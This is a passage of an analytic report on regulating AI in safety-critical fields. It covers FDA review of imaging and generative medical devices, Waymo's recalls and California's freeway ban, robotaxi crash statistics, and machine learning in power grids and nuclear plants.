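The percentages count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between one screening and the next. These interval cancers matter because they tend to be aggressive. They also help show whether a higher detection rate is useful, since a programme can raise that rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial therefore shows that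 one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most women. It does not show whether the software reduces the number of dangerous cancers that are missed, and it did not measure deaths.

The result covers one product, used in one way, in a country where two radiologists normally read each image. US clinics usually have one, so the software would supplement a single reader instead of replacing a second. The result also can't be generalized to another company's mammography software, let alone to a program that looks for strokes.

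Premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, is not enough if the evidence does not cover how doctors use the product. In 1998 the FDA gave this approval to an older technology, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and most US clinics came to use programs of this type. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues compared results for about 324,000 women. Radiologists found 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it. The study was not randomised, but it gave no sign of a benefit.

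Trials like the Swedish one are also slow. Women joined it in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in 2026. A company may release several new versions of its software in that time.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker normally needs a new clearance for any device change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a model improves with more data, its maker would have to either file frequent submissions or leave a worse version in use. A predetermined change control plan avoids this problem by listing future changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without another submission. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

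A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses what could go wrong. Take an imaginary program that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans of adults. Its maker expects to add a new brand of scanner, so the plan allows retraining on scans from that brand. The maker must test each new version on 400 scans with bleeding that it has kept out of training, 50 of them from the new scanner. The plan sets two conditions:

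- For all 400 scans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of bleeds found must lie wholly above 90 per cent.
- On the new scanner, the program must find at least 45 of the 50 bleeds.

A real plan would also limit false alarms. Version 2 finds 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94 per cent. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023

so the interval starts at about 91.7 per cent, and the program meets the first condition. But it finds only 44 bleeds on the new scanner, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. Had it found 45, the maker could have shipped the update and kept the results on file. Offering the program for children would require a new submission however well it did, because that changes the intended use.

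The test in this example uses only fifty scans, so a version that would find just 85 per cent of bleeds on the new scanner in the long run still has about a 22 per cent chance of finding 45 or more and passing. If the maker can try again with fresh scans, such a version has a slightly better than even chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53). A reviewer therefore has to check the sample sizes and the number of attempts allowed as carefully as the pass mark.

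In January 2025 the FDA also published general draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It covers a product's whole life and recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report results for subgroups of patients and plan for monitoring. It also suggests a model card, a type of summary that is about to be dropped from federal rules for health-record software. The comment period closed in April 2025, and the guidance was still a draft at the end of that year.

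### Generative devices and the two axes

All of this assumes a device with a defined task, such as finding bleeds. Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, does not fit that assumption well. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, cites an UpDoc product, cleared by the agency in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative device, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

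On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, so formal policy on generative devices could take as long.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on changing an insulin dose ranks high, although it too is only advice. Among software that acts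 alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The agency would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, since it can begin with general information and end with instructions for the patient. Missing an emergency and sending everyone to the emergency department both count as failures.

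Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in the standard method for assessing medical device risk. Independence stands in for probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient if nobody checks it. This is reasonable, but supervision helps only if the supervisor catches errors, and the automation bias that concerns the FDA in sepsis alerts affects supervisors too. A doctor who approves 200 drafted prescriptions in an afternoon may add little protection. The paper also gives no numbers comparable to safety integrity levels, and Covington points out that it does not link positions on the grid to device classes or amounts of evidence.

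### Testing competence

No one can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests borrowing from the way medicine assesses doctors. Doctors qualify by passing exams and working under supervision, although no one has watched them treat every disease. A generative device would first be tested on a set of non-clinical benchmarks and then undergo "clinical confirmation."

Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and indicates when its answers are uncertain. Four concern clinical skill, such as adjusting a dose for a patient's weight and kidney function. Two cover whether the device answers reworded questions consistently and performs equally well for different groups of patients. The last applies to agents, which carry out tasks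 in several steps, and includes whether they stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. The maker could run the device on past patient data, or run it in a hospital with its outputs hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge how the device handles real cases, or run a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more confirmation, but not every device would need a prospective study. Makers would have to test the finished product, not just the language model it uses.

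An exam works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can explain a difficult drug interaction is unlikely to confuse milligrams with grams. Language models can be much more uneven, so a high average score is weaker evidence of how they will do on questions outside the test. The consistency benchmarks address part of this problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has a related objection to the word "competency", which it says implies general, human-like ability. It asks for tests of specific tasks instead.

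Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper does not explain how a maker should specify what a device should do when its outputs vary, which is the specification problem from the start of the report. In Lenz's view, benchmarking and clinical confirmation are verification and validation under new names, and both need such a specification. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA does suggest judging a device against either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. That would set how good a device has to be on average, but not which errors are unacceptable however rare they are.

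### Evidence after sale instead of before

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for this monitoring, including repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks who should do this work, and whether other AI systems could do some of it.

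Innolitics strongly favours requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and lets a company spend less before it has revenue. The firm's clients would benefit from the change, but its argument about the limits of such studies is sound, as the varying performance of Epic's sepsis model across hospitals showed.

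How well monitoring catches errors depends on how much of a device's use is reviewed. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 1,000 and holds 50,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review 100 random conversations a month, they will take ten months on average to find the first such error, and the device will have made about 500 by then. A second AI system could screen every conversation and send the suspicious ones to clinicians, though it may miss the same errors as the first. Wide use alone may not reveal such errors either, as the case of Epic's model showed.

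The FDA's TEMPO pilot already exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Lenz doubts that the idea will spread, because the agency has long said that data gathered after sale could fill some gaps but has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

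A generative device can also change without its maker doing anything if another company supplies and updates its language model. The paper asks how makers should detect this. It also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially give the FDA details of the model's training data, known failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Without an arrangement like this, a change control plan covers only changes the device maker knows about.

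### The dispute in the comments

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about regulatory burden. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in concept but says that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It fears that a small change in placement could greatly change the requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. The Chamber is right about the boundaries, and its request for worked examples would be easy to grant. Its objection about patient software is weaker, because patients usually have less of the knowledge needed to spot a wrong answer.

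*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telemedicine lobby ATA Action wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. In rural areas, the alternative may be a wait of several months. This is a fair way to weigh benefits, and it would favour approval of some imperfect tools. But a company can sell the same tool in cities, where patients could see a doctor instead.

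The legal questions are harder to settle by revising the paper, which deliberately leaves open whether the FDA has the powers it would need. Lenz thinks the ideas for premarket review fit existing processes but that the monitoring ideas may require new authority. Under the proposed trade, the agency would therefore be accepting weaker evidence in return for duties it might not be able to enforce. The Chamber argues that statute determines a device's class and route, so a position on the grid cannot change them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports legal experts' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the US, states license doctors, and a federal test of clinical competence for software looks rather like a licence.

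The third dispute is over who should be responsible for errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. When the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025, MedTech Dive reported that medical groups took a similar position, while device companies opposed new requirements and patients wanted stronger reporting.

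Developers and providers each have an interest in who must do the monitoring, but the providers have a good case that developers should monitor the model itself. Only the developer can compare performance across many hospitals and fix what is wrong. But a developer often cannot see what happened to the patient afterwards, and cannot control whether a hospital uses the tool on patients it was never meant for. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so, and that hospitals should vet what they use. A workable rule would probably make developers responsible for monitoring and require hospitals to supply the outcome data, which small hospitals would need help to collect.

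Britain is also still working out its approach. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a programme, AI Airlock, in which companies test AI devices under supervision so that the regulator can learn where its rules fall short. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Britain has already tightened its general rules on monitoring devices after sale. Since June 2025, makers have had to monitor devices in use more actively and report serious incidents within 15 days, down from 30. The FDA, by contrast, is considering whether to rely on monitoring that it may lack the power to require. Officials from both agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

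## Driverless cars, where US regulators mostly act after deployment

A company must give the FDA some evidence before selling tumour-detecting software in the US, but it does not have to give the federal government any before putting driverless cars on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, does not approve cars before sale. Under a 1966 law, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the agency checks some of them afterwards.

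The federal standards cover things like brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection. They contain no test of driving competence, because regulators assumed a human driver whom a state would test and license. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, built much of its fleet from ordinary electric Jaguars that keep their steering wheels and pedals. Such a car can meet every federal standard even if its software drives badly. The software includes learned components that recognise objects and predict how other road users will move. A company needs a federal exemption only if it removes equipment the standards require, such as mirrors or a brake pedal.

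### How the federal regulator finds out

NHTSA learns of problems from crash reports, complaints and the news. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the crash report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation.

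When a maker decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and a recall follows. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to cars the company itself owns. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first investigate and let the maker contest the finding, so nearly all recalls are voluntary. NHTSA does not approve the repair in advance, though it can ask later whether the repair worked.

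A long dispute over school buses shows how slow regulation after deployment can be. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October, citing a media report. NHTSA said the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, near children who were getting off.

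The school district in Austin then reported 19 similar violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school times. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All 3,067 cars had the new software when Waymo filed the recall.

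The violations continued, and cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reported. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had failed. That question had by then been open for eleven months, a long time when the danger was to children crossing a road. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

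### What California's permits add

Some states require more than the federal government does. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public (deployment). The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

An applicant for deployment has to define the car's operational domain, certify that it will not drive itself outside that domain, describe how it was tested and explain how police can deal with it. The DMV does not run its own driving test. Its main advantage over NHTSA is that its permits specify where and when the cars may run, so it can withdraw part of that permission without proving a defect. Since July 2026, state law has also let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

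### The closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal Waymo committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

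The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June a more senior Waymo board decided on a recall. The company began installing new software on 16 June, intended to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The remedy did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. About a day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A motorist filmed that attempt, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"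 warning*.

On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The order applied to both its deployment and its driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where construction crews work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and required corrections after the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

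Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company chose to stop them in the last three, where California has no authority. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel and that rides on ordinary streets continued.

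### Two recalls, one without a fix

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in these incidents, so the crash-reporting order alone might not have brought them to NHTSA's attention. Waymo's own monitoring, the DMV and a passing motorist's camera did more to reveal them. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

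Federal procedure allows a recall like this. Waymo had filed one in May 2026 because its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA accepted the recall and told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. The agency could do the same in November and open an investigation, but the state order had already taken the cars off most of the freeways involved.

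The second recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions but did not stay stopped when something briefly hid the officer from view, and there was a collision. A human driver would remember that the officer was there. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so by the time NHTSA and Claims Journal's readers learned of the problem, the company considered it solved. NHTSA can check that claim, but the school bus case suggests that the check may come late.

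### Cruise and the limits of self-reporting

Regulation after deployment depends heavily on what companies disclose, as California regulators learned in 2023 from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

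Cruise staff showed officials video of the crash the next day. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings, and that the staff had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the car's safety. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

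Any developer might have a technical failure like the original misreading, but the regulators cared more about the omission, because the company owns the logs and cameras that hold most of the evidence about a driverless crash. Waymo's recall reports also rely on Waymo's own data to identify which vehicles have a defect.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has a good answer to much of this, because its cars seem to crash far less than people do. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

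Waymo's researchers described the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using an earlier 56.7 million miles. They counted the company's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same cities, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars spend the most time. They also raised the human crash total, because police never hear about many minor crashes. The federal government estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported.

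Most of the reduction remains without that last adjustment, which looks like the easiest one to abuse. If the method yields 1,000 injury crashes for human drivers over some distance, it yields 180 for Waymo, which is the 82 per cent reduction. If every human injury crash had reached the police, the human figure would be 680, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because random variation would typically move Waymo's 180 by a couple of dozen.

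The comparison with the average driver is more debatable, because that average includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars with poor brakes. A sober driver in a new car is a harder standard to meet, and arguably the right one for a company that wants to replace taxis.

Waymo has an interest in the result because it needs permission to expand. It also chose the method and supplied the mileage, though outsiders can check its crash count against public reports. The best-known outside comparison, which used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re, was only partly independent because Waymo employees helped to write it. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The gap was nearly as wide against recent car models with modern safety features. Liability claims also depend on fault, so they measure something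 slightly different from crash counts.

I don't expect a fair recount to overturn the main finding for city streets, but that finding doesn't extend to freeways, because the 2025 paper covered only surface streets. A crash rate would also leave out the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn, since none caused a collision, so a car with an excellent crash record could still drive at speed into a space where people are working.

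### What the mileage can establish about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the mileage proves less about them. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. By the 3/p rule from the start of the report, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does better than that takes

3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

without a death. Waymo has now driven slightly more than this, but not without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 525 million miles.

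Both crashes should count, even though neither seems to have been Waymo's fault, because the human rate of 1.2 also includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Leaving out Waymo's blameless crashes would mean leaving them out of the human rate too, which would lower that rate and lengthen the distance needed for the comparison. Using the national figure also somewhat favors Waymo, because it includes rural roads, where deaths per mile are more common than in cities.

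| Claim about deaths, at 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|
| Below the US average | 250 million |
| Below half the US average | 500 million |
| 82 per cent below the US average | 1.4 billion |

The 82 per cent figure is for injury crashes and may not hold for deaths. A fleet with far fewer serious crashes should probably cause fewer deaths, but nobody has yet measured this.

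The calculation also treats all the miles as the work of one unchanging driver. Waymo updates its software often, runs two generations of its driving system and added public freeway rides only in late 2025. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and averaged roughly 3.4 million a week over the following year. At that rate, a version in use for nine weeks would cover about 30 million miles. If nobody died in that time, its record would show only that its death rate was below 10 per 100 million miles, or about eight times the human average.

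Throwing away all the miles driven on older software versions would be too strict, because a change to how the car reads traffic cones should have little effect on how it turns left. But the June update also changed how the software ranks hazards, which could affect the car's behaviour outside construction zones. A company that pools miles from different versions therefore needs an argument for why the older miles still count, supported by tests that compare the versions in the same situations.

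### What the road-vehicle standards cover

Carmakers have several standards for making such arguments. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the international standards divide the work. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, starts from the safety case.

| Standard | What it covers | Example at a closed lane |
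|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera fails, so the car misses the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing is broken but perception, decisions or the specification are inadequate | The car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data and their monitoring in use | The training data contain too few closed lanes at night |
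| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case for an autonomous product is complete and well supported | The safety case has no argument about officers who close a road by hand |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. That last factor changes a great deal when there is no driver, because the system must handle alone any fault that a person could have corrected with a tug on the wheel.

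Waymo's freeway failures mostly fall under ISO 21448, because the recall report describes misjudgements by equipment that was apparently working. The standard requires developers to reduce the risk from known situations in which a system that is working properly behaves dangerously, and to search for unknown ones. It cannot define how much searching is enough. A developer that has tested a thousand construction zones may still not have tested one where the cones are far apart and a truck is braking in the next lane.

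UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, calls for independent assessment, and requires the developer to track measurements that would show whether the safety argument still holds once the cars are in use. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. ISO/TS 5083 is meant to bring the international standards together for cars that drive without human supervision.

No federal rule requires a robotaxi company to follow any of these standards. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British developer Wayve, doubt that standards alone can justify an end-to-end system, in which a learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Too few validated standards exist for that technology, so a developer has to build much of the safety argument itself, and no US federal official has to read it before the cars are deployed.

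### Places that require approval first

In Britain, by contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone may use it as one. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". A named company becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a service with no one in charge on board needs a licensed operator. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report shaped the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

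The Act also addresses the problem that Cruise exposed. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information, as can the senior manager responsible. Most of the scheme is not yet in operation, so there is no British record to compare with Waymo's. The government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

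UN rules already require approval for a narrower kind of automation. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. In countries that apply it, an authority audits how the maker manages safety and has the system tested before sale. For some hazards, such as another car cutting in, the regulation uses a model of a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, which gives testers a definite standard.

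In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them on for a vote that June. The rules combine a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring in use. They come in two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that countries with self-certification, such as the US, could adopt.

Requiring approval before deployment might not have prevented the first incidents in Phoenix, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, since an assessor can overlook the same situations as a developer. It would probably have made more difference in June. An authority that had to approve the return to freeways could have demanded evidence that the new software worked at closures unlike those of April and May. Requiring approval would also delay deployment, and if the 82 per cent figure is anywhere near right,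 keeping such cars off city streets for years would lead to more injuries. That argument is much weaker for freeways, where there is less evidence and the company has already had to withdraw twice.

### Federal bills and rules

Federal policy has so far concentrated on making deployment easier. In 2025 NHTSA simplified its crash-reporting order and announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windscreen wipers and gear displays. The revisions would help companies build cars without manual controls, but they would not add a test of how well the cars drive. Earlier that year the agency had proposed AV STEP, a programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases and safety management. Participation would be voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could stay out.

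Congress has been trying to write a law since at least 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which stalled in the Senate. A House subcommittee advanced a new bill of the same name in February 2026. It would require developers to have a safety case, which would be a real change. It would also raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year per maker and restrict the states' power to regulate how automated vehicles perform. Depending on the final wording, that restriction could take away the kind of power California used in November, and NHTSA has no equally quick substitute.

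## Power, water and nuclear plants, where most AI guidance is voluntary

US power and water companies don't have to report a forecasting model's mistakes, unless a mistake contributes to an outage large enough that they would have to report it anyway. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report their crashes to a federal regulator. Few of the rules on utilities' control systems mention machine learning. Nuclear plant operators, however, have to justify the safety of whatever technology they use.

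### What utilities use machine learning for

Most documented uses are forecasts and maintenance advice. A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, so its operators forecast demand, wind and sunshine. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning models for forecasting in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Britain's grid operator uses solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, whose model was trained on satellite images of clouds. Yorkshire Water has used a model to predict sewer blockages from rainfall and sensor readings.

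*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries, gives a maintenance example in which a fictional model warns of a generator's failure 30 days ahead. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and generators.) The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the utility had cut back its ordinary inspections because it trusted the model.

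There is less evidence about tools that advise operators in real time. ERCOT's paper describes how such tools can give recommendations at critical moments, which is weaker evidence than a record of their use. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, concluded from its own trials that the technology's potential would not "be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). One clear deployment is at Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant, where staff have searched technical documents since 2024 with a generative AI tool that has no control over the reactor.

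Direct control is the least documented use, though it isn't new. At the Baldwin coal plant in Illinois, neural networks adjusted the fuel and air in the boilers without operator intervention. The US Department of Energy helped to fund that project from 2004. According to CISA, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, but the agency names no plants. Utilities publish little about these systems and no public US register lists them, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

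Protection is a special form of control, in which a device disconnects equipment when it detects a fault. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the IEEE PSRC, an engineering committee on protective relays, lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults among its emerging applications. A broken power line that lands on dry ground can cause such a fault. The line can start a fire or electrocute someone, but so little current flows that an ordinary relay may not detect the fault.

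### A wrong forecast, followed through the grid

Suppose a model forecasts that demand will peak at 70,000 megawatts (MW) tomorrow evening. It learned from past winters, but many homes have since switched to electric heating, and the real peak will be 74,000 MW. If the operator schedules enough power stations to meet the forecast, plus 2,500 MW in reserve, the grid will be 1,500 MW short.

Staff will probably see during the afternoon that demand is running above the forecast. They can start fast gas turbines, import power from neighbouring grids or pay factories to use less. If that is not enough, they order local companies to cut off groups of customers in turn.

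If they act too slowly, the generators slow down under the extra load, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles per second (Hz). Relays in substations measure the frequency and automatically disconnect blocks of customers, starting at 59.3 Hz in Texas, which reduces demand and lets the frequency recover. This conventional protection doesn't use the forecast, so an error in the model cannot stop it from working.

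Texas came close to the limit of this protection in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power stations and their gas supplies. Machine learning was not the cause. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, generators would have started disconnecting to avoid damage, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators prevented this by cutting power to millions of people. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from exposure to cold.

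On a grid, the protective action can itself kill people, whereas closing the valve early at the gas plant at the start of this report causes little more than lost production. A bad forecast can therefore do serious harm even if every relay works perfectly, so a utility can't excuse a poor model by pointing to the backup.

Conventional protection can also spread a failure. In August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators didn't realise that they were losing lines. The power shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Relays then disconnected line after line, mostly as their settings required, and about 50 million people lost power. A relay protects one line or machine, and protecting the whole network also takes people who know its condition. If a machine-learning tool wrongly showed that the grid was stable, operators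 could miss a growing failure as FirstEnergy's did.

### Why the backup is usually conventional

CISA tells utilities to make sure any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when it should. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

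Human supervision helps with decisions that take minutes, such as whether to start another power station, but people are too slow to stop a short circuit, which relays have to clear in about a tenth of a second. CISA warns that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The final safeguard therefore has to be automatic. One advantage of a frequency relay is that an engineer can write its rule in one line and test it on a bench.

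The backup also has to be independent. Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command on one in 100 of the occasions that matter, and a relay fails to stop such a command one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through on

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

of those occasions. But suppose both devices read the same voltage sensor, and on one occasion in 2,000 it gives a false reading that misleads them both. The combination then fails at least once in 2,000 occasions, however good the controller and the relay are. NFPA 85, the US code for large boilers, avoids this by requiring the system that shuts off the burners to have its own logic, inputs and power supply. At a plant like Baldwin, a neural network can then tune the boiler without having any say in whether it trips.

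High-impedance faults do not fit this pattern, because the conventional relay detects them poorly, which is why engineers want a learned detector. As at the gas plant, they can let the detector trip a line itself and never let it block a trip by the relay. But the relay cannot be relied on to catch the fallen lines that the detector misses, and each false trip cuts off customers.

### Guidance and its legal force

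| Document | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind utilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland security framework | Published in November 2024 | No |
| CISA's principles | Published in December 2025 | No |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Announced in April 2026 | No, it will be a guide |
| NERC's cybersecurity standards | In force | Yes, but they have no specific rules for AI |
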